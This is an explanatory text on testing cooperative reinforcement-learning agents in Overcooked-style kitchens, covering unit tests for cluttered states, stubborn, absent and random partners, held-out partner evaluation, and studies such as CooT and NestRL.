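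Agents that earn high returns in new kitchens may still do poorly on the five types of state test. The generators move the stations and the cooks' starting squares, but they do not scatter loose dishes or leave a soup on a counter. An agent could therefore practise in billions of kitchens and seldom see a cluttered one. Running the state tests in generated kitchens would show how well these agents handle unusual states.

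## Tests of unexpected partner behaviour

In a partner test, the kitchen can be in an ordinary state, but the other cook does something that the tested agent's training partners seldom did. Knott and colleagues wrote three types of partner test in which the agent can work out the right response from the current state alone. The agent needs memory to respond to partners who stand idle or act at random, and the next section covers those tests.

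### The three types

In one type of test, the agent needs an object such as an onion, but the partner is standing in the only square from which a cook can reach the onion dispenser. The agent passes if it picks up an onion from a counter instead. This onion can be further away than the dispenser, and is the right choice only because the partner will not move, whereas in the similar state test the counter onion is nearer. An agent that passes the state test but fails this one can use objects on counters but does not notice that its usual route is blocked.

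Another type of test starts with both cooks holding the same kind of object, with the partner closer to using it. For example, one soup is ready and each cook has a dish. The agent should put its dish on a counter to free its hands for the next job. If it follows the partner to the pot, it can't use its dish and may block the partner's way out. The success criterion assumes that the partner will collect the soup. If the partner stood still, the agent would do better to keep its dish and collect the soup itself.

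In the remaining type, the agent is standing in the partner's path and has to move out of the way.

### The partner who will not give way

The stubborn partner, which insists on delivering the soup it is carrying, is an example of this last type. Cooks can't walk through each other, so if they meet in a passage one square wide, one of them has to back out. Such meetings are common in Bottleneck, one of the four new layouts, because the cooks must often use a corridor that only one can pass through at a time.

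The agent does not know whether its partner is stubborn, but a worked example with made-up numbers shows that it hardly needs to. Suppose that backing out costs the pair 4 time steps. If the agent stays put and the partner is flexible, the partner goes round, which costs 2 steps. If the agent stays put and the partner is stubborn, nobody moves for the remaining 200 steps of the game. Let $p$ be the probability that the partner is stubborn. The expected cost of staying put is

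$$2(1-p)+200p=2+198p$$

This exceeds the 4 steps that backing out takes whenever $p$ is above 2/198, or about 1%. The agent should therefore give way unless it is almost certain that its partner will. Remembering an earlier collision with this partner would raise $p$, but the agent should already be giving way.

An agent with memory can also wait a few steps and back out only if the partner keeps pushing. A policy without memory can't do this, because the kitchen looks the same at every step of the standoff, so the policy assigns the same probabilities to its actions each time. If it always stays put, the standoff never ends. If it backs out with a probability of 10% per step, the standoff lasts ten steps on average. To end such standoffs, Knott and colleagues made their planning agent take random actions after it has been stuck for some time, until it is free. The agent makes no other use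 of the past.

An agent that always gives way will pass the test with a partner who never yields, even though two such agents may both back out of a passage, both walk in again and meet in the middle. If each agent independently gives way with probability $c$, the chance that exactly one does is $2c(1-c)$, which is at most 50%. A test with a partner who also gives way could reveal this problem, but it would be hard to say which agent should go first.

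### Scripts, clones and planning agents

A test needs a program to play the partner, and the designer can choose among three kinds. The simplest is a fixed script, such as "walk towards the serving area, and if something is in the way, try again". It behaves the same way in every rollout, so any variation in the result comes from the tested agent. But somebody has to write it, and a script for one game is of little use in another.

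Once recordings exist, a partner cloned from human recordings takes less effort to design, and its habits come from real people. But the designer can't program it to be stubborn, so in some rollouts it may step aside and let the agent reach its goal without giving way. Clones are also unreliable in states the recordings don't cover, and many tests begin in such states.

The planning agent lies between these two, because the designer can adjust how it chooses its tasks and paths. One setting, called compliance, is the probability that it takes avoiding action after bumping into the other cook. Setting this to zero would be one way to build the stubborn partner. Other settings control how many tasks ahead the agent plans, how often it pauses, and whether it allows for the other cook when it plans a route.

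Another setting controls how often it strays from the shortest path. Let $c(a)$ be the length of the best path that begins with action $a$. In the standard form of this model, the probability of choosing $a$ is

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{-\beta c(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\beta c(a')}}$$

With $\beta=0$ the agent moves at random. When it chooses between two paths that differ in length by one step, it takes the shorter one 73% of the time with $\beta=1$ and practically always with $\beta=20$. Knott and colleagues used values from 1 to 20. They first fitted all the settings to recorded human games, but the resulting partners were rather similar, so they adjusted the settings by hand and played with the new partners to check that they still seemed human. The fitted agents paused on about 60% of time steps, because people can't think and press keys fast enough to act on every one.

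Control matters more than realism in a short test. A real person carrying a soup might well push forward for a few seconds, so a script that does the same is believable for that long. Nobody would push forward for 200 time steps, so the score from a whole game with that script would be a poor measure of how well an agent plays with people.

### Why the partner can't be an unrestricted adversary

Instead of inventing difficult partners, a tester could let a program search for the partner that makes the agent do worst. This works in competitive games, where an opponent is supposed to make things difficult. Knott and colleagues explain why it fails in a cooperative one. In many layouts, the partner can simply stand at the serving area, so that nobody delivers anything. In the notation used earlier, with $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\rho$ for the partner's, this means that

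$$\min_{\rho}J(\pi,\rho)=0\quad\text{for every }\pi$$

If a partner can prevent all reward, the best cooking agent and one that walks into walls get the same worst-case score, so searching for the worst partner doesn't distinguish good agents from bad ones. Training against such a partner would be equally pointless because no action would ever earn a reward.

The obvious fix is to limit what the adversary may do, but the results then depend heavily on the limits chosen. Knott and colleagues warn that an agent trained with a constrained adversary may not do well with real people. Their dispenser test avoids the problem on a small scale. The partner obstructs the agent, but the designer has left an onion on the counter, so a competent agent can still succeed.

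### Average return with held-out partners

Researchers more often evaluate an agent by having it play full games with partners it did not meet in training and averaging the return, the total reward in a game. Knott and colleagues also calculated such an average, the validation reward, to compare with their tests. They used 20 partners, ten of them clones trained on a separate part of the human data and ten of them planning agents with hand-picked settings. The result depends heavily on which partners are used, and later projects have chosen them in different ways.

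Some benchmarks, such as the multi-player game collection Melting Pot, come with official bots to use as partners. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used Melting Pot's cooperative mining game, which has three bots: a cooperator, a defector and a mixture of the two. They ran 100 games with each bot and averaged the tested agent's reward over all 300. Their own agent averaged 213.5, compared with 171.3 and 153.1 for agents trained by two earlier methods. Results are easy to compare because every research group can use the same bots. But three bots are a narrow sample of possible partners, and an agent could raise its overall average by playing better with the cooperator even if it did worse with the defector.

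Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, wanted partners with their own preferences. They built a kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup, but tomatoes take many extra steps to fetch. They then applied fictitious co-play, an established method that trains a population of self-play agents and uses them and their earlier versions as practice partners for a final agent. Every member of the population learned to cook only onion soup. When the final agent met a person who was using tomatoes, it kept adding onions, and the mixed soups were worthless.

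Their remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each practice partner a secret reward function of its own. Let $\phi(s,a,b)$ be a list of numbers recording which events occur at a time step, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and let $w$ be a list of weights. The partner's reward is

$$R_w(s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^{\top}w$$

A partner with a large positive weight on tomatoes will fetch them even when onions would earn more points. The researchers draw the weights at random, train a partner for each draw and remove near-duplicates. They also prove that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward function can account for it, though that function need not be a weighted sum like these. The proof does not cover people who change their behaviour in response to the agent.

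Yu and colleagues tested their agent with models learned from human data, real people, and hand-written scripts with strong biases. They made sure that the scripts differed from anything in the training population. This is a useful check, because results with partners made by the same procedure as the training partners could overstate the agent's robustness. The agent did better than the alternatives with all three kinds of partner, and its lead was larger with the scripts than with the learned models. As in a unit test, the experimenters controlled how the scripted partners behaved, but they scored whole games by reward instead of checking particular responses.

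*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turns the idea of hidden preferences into a general evaluation toolkit. "ZSC" stands for zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without practising together. The test partners receive the ordinary game reward plus a weighted sum of events. The game reward is meant to stop them from sabotaging the agent, which is the problem with the unrestricted adversary. Limits on the size and number of the weights also rule out very strange behaviour.

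The toolkit trains each candidate partner together with an approximate *best response*, an agent that has learned to play as well as possible with that one partner. It then selects the partners whose best responses differ most. This is more useful than selecting the partners that differ most from one another, because two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. For example, two cooks may carry onions by different routes, but if neither ever touches a dish, the agent has to deliver the soups in both cases.

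To measure diversity, the researchers count how often each event occurs in a best response's games and write the counts as a vector $\theta_i$. The matrix $K$ has entries $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$, and its determinant is the diversity score. For two vectors of length 1 whose dot product is $c$, this gives

$$\det K=\det\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}=1-c^2$$

The score is 0 if the two best responses are identical and 1 if they have no events in common. Adding a partner that needs exactly the same response as one already in the set makes the determinant zero, however large the set is.

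The best responses also help with scoring. Suppose an agent scores 40 with a slow partner and 150 with a fast one, while the best responses to those partners score 50 and 300. The agent's score is higher with the fast partner, but it reached only 50% of what was possible, compared with 80% with the slow one. Wang and colleagues' measure, best-response proximity, makes this kind of comparison. It would also help identify a partner who blocks the serving area, because even the best response would score nothing.

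Yang and colleagues applied this procedure to two cooking games, Burrito and Overcooked. For Burrito, they defined nine preferences, such as liking or disliking washing plates, and divided them into three groups of three. Each group gives $2^3=8$ combinations, for a total of 24 candidate partners per kitchen. For Overcooked, they drew 60 candidates from Wang and colleagues' list of events. They trained every candidate with its best response, recorded five games for each pair, and selected the 12 partners with the highest determinant. The tested agent played five games with each partner from each of the two starting positions, for a total of $12\times2\times5=120$ games.

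Held-out partners can also differ in how they were trained. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) used partners that all aimed to deliver soups but had received different bonuses during training, such as for picking up dishes or staying near a pot. In one kitchen, an agent trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 26.8 with these partners, and one trained by another established method scored 20.6. Groups of ten agents that voted on each action scored up to 131.4. Ten agents trained with the same bonuses scored 67.4, so voting explains part of the gain. Powell and colleagues report only rewards, so it is unclear what the low-scoring agents did wrong. They may, for example, have collided with a partner that lingered by the pot or fetched the same ingredients as their partner.

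### What each method can find

Full games can reveal faults that no test designer has thought of. A designer who assumes that every cook wants to score as many points as possible will not write a test about a partner who dislikes onions, but a varied enough set of partners may include one. Full games also test how the agent and its partner divide the work over time. An agent might respond sensibly in every short test and still spend a whole game fetching the same ingredient as its partner.

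After a full game reveals a fault, a unit test can isolate it. A state test could use a pot that already contains two tomatoes, where the agent should not add an onion, whoever its partner is. A partner-memory test could use an empty pot, where the right ingredient depends on what the partner has been fetching. An agent that passed only the first test would be able to avoid spoiling a soup but not to adapt to its partner's choice of ingredient. Either fault would make the average return low.

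Testing a single situation can also expose a fault that testing with held-out partners misses. If every held-out partner steps aside, an agent that never gives way may lose almost no score. Its score will drop only if the set includes a partner who does not yield, and Wang and colleagues' limits on strange behaviour make extreme partners less likely. Those limits are reasonable for estimating ordinary performance, but real participants in the 2019 experiments did block the agent's way.

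### Counting collisions and hand-offs

Some recent studies measure behaviour during full games as well as the final score. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (May 2026) reports collisions per delivery in games with people, where a collision is an attempted move that fails because the other player is in the way. Each participant played 35 games, one for each combination of seven training methods and five kitchens, and rated the pair's coordination after each game. The researchers' own agents, which had practised with partners trained to avoid certain states, had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings.

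The figures below are the study's counts of events in the games, averaged per 60-second game with a person across the five kitchens. A "pass" means handing an object to the other player, and a "receive" means taking one from them.

| Training method | Deliveries | Passes | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fictitious co-play | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Partners that act partly at random | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
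| Partners that avoid certain states | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The last two methods had similar numbers of deliveries, the only thing the game rewards, but games with the state-avoiding method's agents had three times as many receives. Those agents seem to have made more use of what people handed them, which would barely show in the score alone. Fictitious co-play had slightly more passes than any other method in the table but few deliveries, so a high number of passes is not in itself a sign of success.

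Collisions per delivery is harder to interpret because it depends on both the number of collisions and the number of deliveries. If the self-play agents and the state-avoiding method's agents had both collided with people 6 times per game, dividing by the average deliveries in the table would give 5.0 collisions per delivery for the self-play agents and 2.1 for the others. Reporting collisions per minute as well would separate clumsy movement from slow cooking. A collision count also doesn't show who should have moved, but the stubborn-partner test does, because its designer decides this in advance.

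Yang and colleagues broke down their average in another way. Their agents see only the part of the kitchen around them and estimate where an unseen partner is and what it is likely to do. The researchers divided the held-out partners into four groups by how much of the game they spent out of the agent's sight, then compared the full agent with a copy whose estimates they had switched off. The full agent did better in every group, and its advantage was largest with the partners it saw least. An overall average would have shown that the estimates help, but not that they help most when the partner is out of view.

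The State Blocking paper also describes a recorded moment in the Counter Circuit kitchen when a person passes an ingredient to the agent. The self-play agent ignores it, collides with the person and carries on with its own work. The agent trained with state-avoiding partners takes the ingredient and then completes a delivery. A designer could turn this into a unit test by starting the game just after the pass and checking whether the agent picks up the ingredient within a few time steps.

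## Tests that require remembering the partner

Knott and colleagues wrote two types of partner-memory test, in which the agent needs to know what happened earlier in the game. The partner either stands still or acts at random, and the agent has to take over its tasks, for example by delivering a soup that the partner would normally have delivered. An agent doesn't need this knowledge to pick up an ingredient that its partner has just handed over.

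Both types need a kitchen where one cook can do every job. On the Forced Coordination layout, neither cook can make a soup alone, so nobody could take over from an absent partner and the test would have no right answer.

A random partner is harder to compensate for than an absent one. An absent partner stays in one place as an obstacle, but a random one may wander into a corridor, take a dish the agent was about to use, or leave onions on the counters. An agent that copes with an absent partner but not a random one may just be bad at handling clutter. The designer can check this by running a state test with similar clutter and an ordinary partner.

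### Why one frame is not enough

Suppose a partner is holding a dish beside a finished soup. The agent should leave the soup to the partner if the partner has only just paused, but should deliver it if the partner has been inactive for a minute. Both cases can produce the same frame, so a policy without memory has to treat them alike.

Knott and colleagues treat the partner's policy as a hidden variable, which the agent can learn about by watching what the partner does. Write $\theta$ for the partner's type, such as "active" or "absent", and $b_t$ for its action in state $s_t$. After $n$ time steps, Bayes' rule gives

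$$P(\theta\mid\text{history})\ \propto\ P(\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(b_t\mid s_t,\theta)$$

The agent starts with a prior probability for each type and multiplies it by how likely that type was to take each observed action. A trained network needs a way to carry this evidence forward, even if it doesn't do the calculation explicitly. Knott and colleagues therefore gave all their trained agents recurrent networks, so that they could work out their partner's type during a game.

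### How soon to give up on an idle partner

Suppose that an active partner pauses with probability 0.6 at every step, the average for the planning agents fitted to human play, that an absent partner never moves, and that 5% of partners are absent. The last figure is made up for illustration. After $n$ idle steps in a row, the probability that the partner is absent is

$$P(\text{absent}\mid n\text{ idle steps})=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.6^{n}}$$

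This gives a 53% probability that the partner is absent after 6 steps without movement, and 90% after 10. A single movement reduces the probability to zero, because an absent partner cannot move. If partners can also leave in the middle of a game, the agent has to restart its count after each movement.

The formula assumes that pauses are independent, but people's pauses aren't. People often stop to think after finishing a job, and Knott and colleagues gave the planning agent a separate setting to imitate this. Suppose an active partner pauses with probability 0.8 if it has just paused and 0.3 if it has just moved. It still pauses 60% of the time overall, but its pauses are longer, so a row of idle steps is weaker evidence that it has gone.

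| Idle steps in a row | Probability of absence if pauses are independent | Probability of absence if pauses tend to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 12% |
| 6 | 53% | 21% |
| 10 | 90% | 40% |
| 15 | 99% | 67% |
| 22 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The right-hand column is probably closer to human play. In *CooT* (Wang, Chuang et al., 2026), people played Overcooked at about five time steps per second, so ten idle steps last two seconds. Few people would conclude from such a short pause that another player had left the room.

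When the agent should act also depends on the cost of each mistake. If it takes over too early, both cooks go for the same soup and one of them has made a wasted trip. If it takes over too late, the soup sits in the pot. Suppose that the wasted trip costs 6 time steps and that each step spent waiting for an absent partner costs one. Let $p$ be the probability that the partner is absent. Waiting one more step costs the agent $p$ steps on average. It also gives an active partner a 40% chance to move and so save the agent the wasted trip, which is worth $0.4\times6\times(1-p)$ steps. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

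$$p<2.4\,(1-p)$$

which means until $p$ reaches about 71%. With independent pauses, the agent should take over after 8 idle steps. With the longer pauses, an idle partner has only a 20% chance of moving at the next step, and the same calculation gives 13.

If the test starts with no history, the designer has to set a time limit that gives the agent time to watch its partner before it can know what to do. With a very short limit, an agent that waits for evidence would fail, and one that grabs every soup without looking at its partner would pass.

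The agent can recognise a random partner by how often the partner's moves fail to bring it closer to anything useful. Counting idle steps doesn't work, because a random partner chooses "stay put" only one time in six and so looks busier than most people. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80% of a purposeful cook's moves bring it closer to something useful, compared with 40% of a random cook's. Each such move halves the odds that the partner is random, and any other move triples them. If only four of the partner's first ten moves bring it closer, a prior probability of 5% that it is random rises to about 71%.

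### Partners whose behaviour depends on the past

The absent partner and the random partner both follow fixed rules, whatever the agent does. The agent's memory is therefore useful only for working out which rule its partner follows. Once it has done that, it needs no more information about the partner for the rest of the test.

Real partners also have memories, so they learn, return favours, lose patience and change their minds. A partner with a fixed rule chooses its actions from $\rho(b\mid s)$, while one that responds to the past uses $\rho(b\mid s,h)$, where the history $h$ includes the agent's own actions. With the second kind of partner, the agent has to remember its own actions as well as its partner's, and consider how its next action will affect the partner later. Knott and colleagues' definition of a policy allows for such partners, but neither type of memory test includes one.

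In one test from research on ad hoc teamwork (cooperating with strangers without practising together), the experimenter replaces the partner's behaviour partway through and measures how long the agent takes to recover. The agent has to notice that its earlier conclusion about the partner is out of date, so a long memory can be a disadvantage. A reciprocating partner, by contrast, changes its behaviour according to how the agent has treated it, helping an agent that has helped it and ceasing to help one that hasn't.

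A few-shot coordination test measures how much an agent improves over a small number of games with a new partner. Hanabi suits this test because players see everyone's cards except their own and must interpret a limited number of hints, and the same hint can mean different things in different groups. Wang and colleagues, citing work on Hanabi, write that an agent often needs thousands or even millions of games to adapt by further training. No human partner would play that many, so a useful few-shot test must be limited to a handful of games.

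A test designer also has to limit how the partner may change. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games. An agent's failure with an unrestricted partner may therefore not be evidence of a weakness in the agent, as with the adversary who blocks the serving area.

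A unit test could pair the tested agent with a reciprocating partner in a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time. The two cooks meet there repeatedly, and the partner backs out only if the agent backed out at the previous meeting. The agent should therefore take turns with its partner, going ahead if it gave way last time and giving way if it went ahead. After a few practice meetings, the designer scores the agent's first move at each of the next four meetings, before the partner's move reveals the right choice. The agent passes if all four moves are right.

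If the designer makes every meeting look the same, an agent without memory will give way with some fixed probability $c$ each time. It passes only if it gives way at two meetings and goes ahead at the other two, in the right order. This has probability $c^2(1-c)^2$, which is at most 1/16. The designer should first try the test on people, because it is fair only if they can discover the rule during the practice meetings.

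### A high score without memory

Knott and colleagues' own memory tests do not rule out success without memory in this way. They ran the suite on the planning agent, with its settings chosen to make it as capable as possible, and expected it to do badly on the memory tests because it has almost no memory. It passed 75% of them, more than any of the trained agents, even though those agents had recurrent networks.

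The researchers took this as a sign that the tests are reasonable, but it also means that a low score is not good evidence of poor memory, because differences in general skill can be large enough to hide differences in memory. A version of the planning agent fitted to human play, which also had almost no memory, scored only 53%.

An agent could pass without memory, and without noticing that anything is wrong. If a soup is ready and nobody is carrying it, a cook that always does the most urgent job will deliver it, whether its partner is absent, thinking or busy at the other end of the kitchen.

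One of the planning agent's optional checks suggests that the test is harder when the absent partner looks ready to do a job. With this check switched on, the agent looks at whether its partner is holding a useful object or has one in view. If so, it assumes that the partner will do the matching job and removes that job from its own list. An absent partner facing a wall with empty hands doesn't trigger this assumption, but if the partner is holding a dish beside the pot, the agent will keep leaving the delivery to it. The agent would need memory to recognize that this partner has seemed about to deliver the soup for the last 30 steps.

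The pass rate on the memory tests does not show why an agent fails. A recurrent agent that passes 60% of them might recognise absent partners perfectly well but get lost on the way to the pot, in which case it needs better navigation. It might instead need better memory, because it never notices absent partners and passes only the versions that any competent cook would pass.

A control without memory would help show whether the agent uses its memory to pass. The simplest is to rerun the same tests while resetting the agent's recurrent state to its starting value at every time step. If the pass rate stays at 60%, the agent was not using its memory to pass. If it falls, the cause is less certain, because the network may never have had to act mid-game with a blank memory, so the reset could have damaged other skills. Testers can detect this damage by running the state tests with the same resets.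 They can also train a second agent without any memory, which avoids the damage but introduces the ordinary differences between two training runs.

Another remedy is to build the control into the test. The designer prepares two histories that end in the same frame, with the partner beside the soup holding a dish. In one history, the partner has stood there for 30 steps, and the agent should take over. In the other, the partner has just arrived after working steadily, and the agent should leave the soup alone. In both cases, the designer keeps the partner still for the next few steps and records whether the agent starts to take over. An agent without memory starts to take over with the same probability $c$ after either history, so its average score on the pair is exactly 50%, and its chance of getting both right is $c(1-c)$, at most 25%. For example, an agent that always takes over gets one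 right and one wrong.

### Learning about a partner from earlier games

Knott and colleagues suggested that training agents to adapt to their partners during play could bring large gains on the memory tests. Wang and colleagues' CooT (Coordination Transformer) is a recent attempt to build such an agent. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, that takes as input the last five games with the current partner, the current state and a few states before it. Its parameters do not change during play, so it adapts to a partner only through the record of past games it receives.

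The training data came from 36 pairs of agents, each with a partner that had its own preferences and an agent trained as the best response to it. Wang and colleagues built 125 sets of five games for each pair and combined each set with 70 separate states, which gave $36\times125\times70=315{,}000$ examples. For each example, the network had to predict what the best response would do in that state. Because the state did not follow on from the recorded games, the network had to infer the kind of partner from those games and could not succeed by continuing a familiar sequence.

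The researchers tested CooT with 10 or 15 new partners on each layout, for 50 games per partner. They also trained two simpler networks to imitate the same best responses. One used only the current state, and the other was a recurrent network that could remember the current game. Comparing the three agents is fairly close to comparing different amounts of memory. The table shows their average returns.

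| Layout | Current state only | Memory of this game | CooT, with memory of earlier games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 26.2 | 28.1 | 38.3 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 9.0 | 22.0 | 46.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 10.8 | 15.2 | 28.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 108.8 | 105.5 | 129.5 |
| Bothway Coordination | 99.0 | 93.6 | 101.9 |

Memory made the largest difference where the cooks had to agree on a recipe. In the last two kitchens, where the cooks work in mostly separate areas, remembering the current game brought no benefit. CooT still did well in Asymmetric Advantages, so part of its lead may come from the transformer rather than from the earlier games. The lead also depends on the kitchen. In the ordinary Coordination Ring, agents trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play averaged 41.1, slightly more than CooT, though the difference was well within the variation between training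 runs.

Wang and colleagues varied how much CooT could remember by changing the number of earlier games in its input. On the Coordination Ring, its average return was 33.9 with one game, 34.4 with three, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. They think seven games did worse than five because the agent's own behaviour had changed since the oldest games, which made them out of date. The differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs, so the best number of games is uncertain.

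The CooT paper also tests the agent by switching its partner without warning, after several games, for one with different preferences. One partner disliked standing still, one liked it, and one avoided taking dishes from the dispenser. CooT needed one to six games, 3.7 on average, to reach its usual return with the new partner. That is quick compared with retraining but slow for a unit test, which gives the agent only part of one game. CooT adds a game to its record only when the game is over, so if a partner walks away halfway through, the agent has only its short list of recent states to help it notice.

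The human study had 36 participants, who each played eight games in a row with each of four agents. CooT had the highest average return, 63.5 compared with 53.0 for the next best, and half of the participants chose it as the best partner. Nine people said it adapted to them, but 13 had complaints. One wrote that the agent often blocked the way and that the two stood looking at each other for a long time. The average return doesn't show how common such standoffs were, but a designer could reproduce one and test the agent in it directly.

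### Training with partners that adapt back

CooT's training partners had different preferences, but they did not learn from the agent during a game. Biswas and colleagues built NestRL for partners who do. In their kitchen task, two cooks have 40 time steps to complete one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen and neither cook can cross over, so both have to choose the same recipe without talking. The cooks play five games in a row and can remember the earlier ones.

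The training has three levels. The level-0 agents are three scripts, each of which always makes the same salad. A level-1 agent trains with all three and learns to identify which one it is playing with. A level-2 agent then trains with ten level-1 agents, whose parameters are frozen so that the level-2 agent and its partners can't develop habits that only they share. When both agents in a pair learned at the same time, they succeeded in every game with their training partner but in only 19% of games with partners from other training runs.

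Agents that can remember a fixed partner may still cope poorly with an adaptive one. Biswas and colleagues trained five existing types of adaptive agent with the level-0 scripts, which follow fixed rules. These agents succeeded in about 95% of games with the scripts, but in only 35% to 56% of games with level-1 partners, which they had not met before and which were also trying to adapt.

The failures occurred because a level-1 agent learns to wait and see what its partner is making. It chose its recipe after the level-0 script in 85.5% of games. Waiting works with a script that always goes first, but two agents that both wait can use up the whole game. The level-2 agent learned to go first, and did so in 79.6% of its games with new level-1 partners.

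NestRL succeeded in 82% of games with new level-1 partners, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with scripts. The five other types of agent also improved when trained with level-1 partners, succeeding in between 68% and 92% of games. This is good evidence that the choice of training partners matters, whatever the network's design.

Two of these types use the same network, but one clears its memory after every game and the other keeps it for all five. After training with scripts, the agent with the longer memory succeeded in 35% of games with adaptive partners, compared with 50% for the other agent. After training with adaptive partners, it succeeded in 92%, compared with 70%. The comparison is not exact, because each type played with level-1 partners built from its own kind of network, but it suggests that a longer memory helps only if the agent has learned to use it during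 training.

In a larger kitchen with six salads, each level-1 partner could make only two of them, and the agent had to find out which. NestRL succeeded in 77% of games, and the other types of agent, which had trained only with scripts, succeeded in 28% to 41%. NestRL often picked up an ingredient and held it while its partner reacted. Partners who could use the ingredient fetched one of their own after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who could not. NestRL's first ingredient suited the partner in 87% of games, compared with a third for a blind guess. An agent that guessed in the first of the five games and remembered the answer in the other four would also score 87%, since $(\tfrac13+4)/5\approx0.87$. A breakdown by game would show whether NestRL did this.

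When the agent started with an unsuitable ingredient, it switched to a suitable one 61% of the time. When it switched, the pair succeeded in only 21% of games, and they never succeeded if it did not switch. Therefore, even when the agent correctly inferred its partner's abilities, it often did so too late in the game for the pair to succeed.

Biswas and colleagues also tested a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, giving it a written description of the kitchen and a summary of the earlier games. With no training for the task, it succeeded in 89% of games when the partner could make every salad, which was more than NestRL. When the partner's abilities were unknown, it succeeded in only 33%. In that setting, its success rate rose from 16% in the first game to 46% in the fifth, so the summary of earlier games seems to have helped.

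NestRL was also tested with a partner that never acts, much like the absent partner in Knott and colleagues' test. The agent picked up an ingredient in every game, held it for a median of 37 steps, and tried ingredients for different types of partner in 56% of games. A cook can't finish a salad alone in this kitchen, so the agent had no tasks to take over. The experiment therefore shows only that the agent keeps searching when it gets no response.

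NestRL also did better with people. In a study with 25 participants, it delivered a salad in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for an agent of another type. Its success rate rose over the five games, while the other agent's stayed about the same. But people can both lead and follow, and the level-2 agent had trained only with partners who usually wait, so it may have learned to stick to its own recipe whatever its partner does. A unit test could check this by starting the game with a partner who always makes the same salad and has already chopped their ingredient for it. The agent would pass if it brought the matching ingredient.

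## What the pass rates showed in the 2021 experiments

Knott and colleagues wanted to find out whether developers can learn things from pass rates that they can't learn from average reward. They trained agents in many different ways and measured both for each agent. The scores are now out of date because they come from small networks from 2021, but the experiments are still the fullest comparison of the two measures in Overcooked.

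### How the researchers set up the comparison

The four new layouts differ in what makes them difficult. Bottleneck is difficult because the cooks keep meeting in a narrow corridor. Room is a large empty space where play is fairly easy. In Center Objects, the quickest way to move things around is through the middle, which usually has space for only one cook. In Center Pots, both cooks can easily reach the pots, but they have to go around them to get to everything else.

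Knott and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Let $r$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let $A$ be the amount by which the action turned out better than expected. The algorithm adjusts the network to increase the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

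where "clip" keeps $r$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The researchers used $\epsilon=0.05$. If a successful action had a probability of 20%, the algorithm therefore gains nothing by raising it above 21% in that update, so a few lucky games can't distort the policy very much.

They stopped each training run when the reward had not improved for 5 million time steps, which took between 16 and 48 hours. They trained every kind of agent five times, each time with a different seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. In the main experiment, they varied three choices:

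- whether practice games began normally or with diverse starts, that is, from states in recorded human games
- whether the agent practised with one partner or with a population of 20
- whether those partners were clones of human players or planning agents

This gives eight kinds of agent and, with four layouts and five seeds, $8\times4\times5=160$ training runs. With eight runs at a time, that is 13 to 40 days of computing. A further experiment used diverse starts throughout, with either a mixed population of ten clones and ten planning agents or populations of up to 500 planning agents.

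The clones in a population all learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random seeds, because no participant had played enough games to train a personal clone. When an agent practised with a single clone, the researchers gave it the best of the 20.

For each agent, the researchers calculated pass rates from 50 rollouts and the validation reward with 20 held-out partners, half of them clones and half planning agents. The human games used to train the held-out clones had a similar average reward to those used to train the training clones, and none of the held-out planning agents had the same settings as a training partner. The researchers intended the validation reward only as a comparison for the pass rates, not as a measure of robustness.

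Before running the experiments, they made five predictions:

1. Pass rates and validation reward would often lead to different conclusions.
2. Diverse starts would raise pass rates on state tests.
3. Practising with planning agents would raise pass rates on state tests more than practising with clones.
4. Practising with a population would raise pass rates, especially on tests of unexpected partners.
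5. A mixed population would work better than an equally large population of either kind alone.

### How the planning agent works

The planning agent was both a practice partner and a standard of comparison. At each time step, it lists the jobs to be done, such as putting an onion in the pot or delivering a soup, and ranks them by priority. It then chooses a job in one of two ways, and a setting controls how often it uses each. In greedy mode, it takes the job with the highest priority or, if two are tied, the one that takes fewer steps. In joint mode, it looks for a plan that lets the two cooks complete the first $N$ jobs between them in the fewest steps.

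Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the most urgent job is to deliver a soup and the next is to fetch an onion. The agent needs 10 steps for the soup and 3 for the onion, while its partner needs 4 for the soup and 12 for the onion. A greedy agent goes for the soup, and if the partner fetches the onion, the two jobs take 22 steps in total. A joint plan gives the soup to the partner and the onion to the agent, for a total of 7. However, if the partner has left the keyboard, nobody delivers the soup under the joint plan.

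After choosing a job, the agent sets a smaller goal, such as picking up an onion. Another setting is the probability that it keeps this goal at the next time step instead of planning again. It always plans again once it achieves the goal. It then looks for a path, sometimes allowing for its partner's movements, and takes a step along it. The settings described earlier make it pause, bump into people or choose a poor route, as a person might.

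The planning agent works all this out from the current state, so it treats a stray plate as one more object to use or walk around, whereas the plate might disrupt a neural network's play. Knott and colleagues therefore expected the planning agent to be much more robust than the trained agents, though possibly worse in ordinary games.

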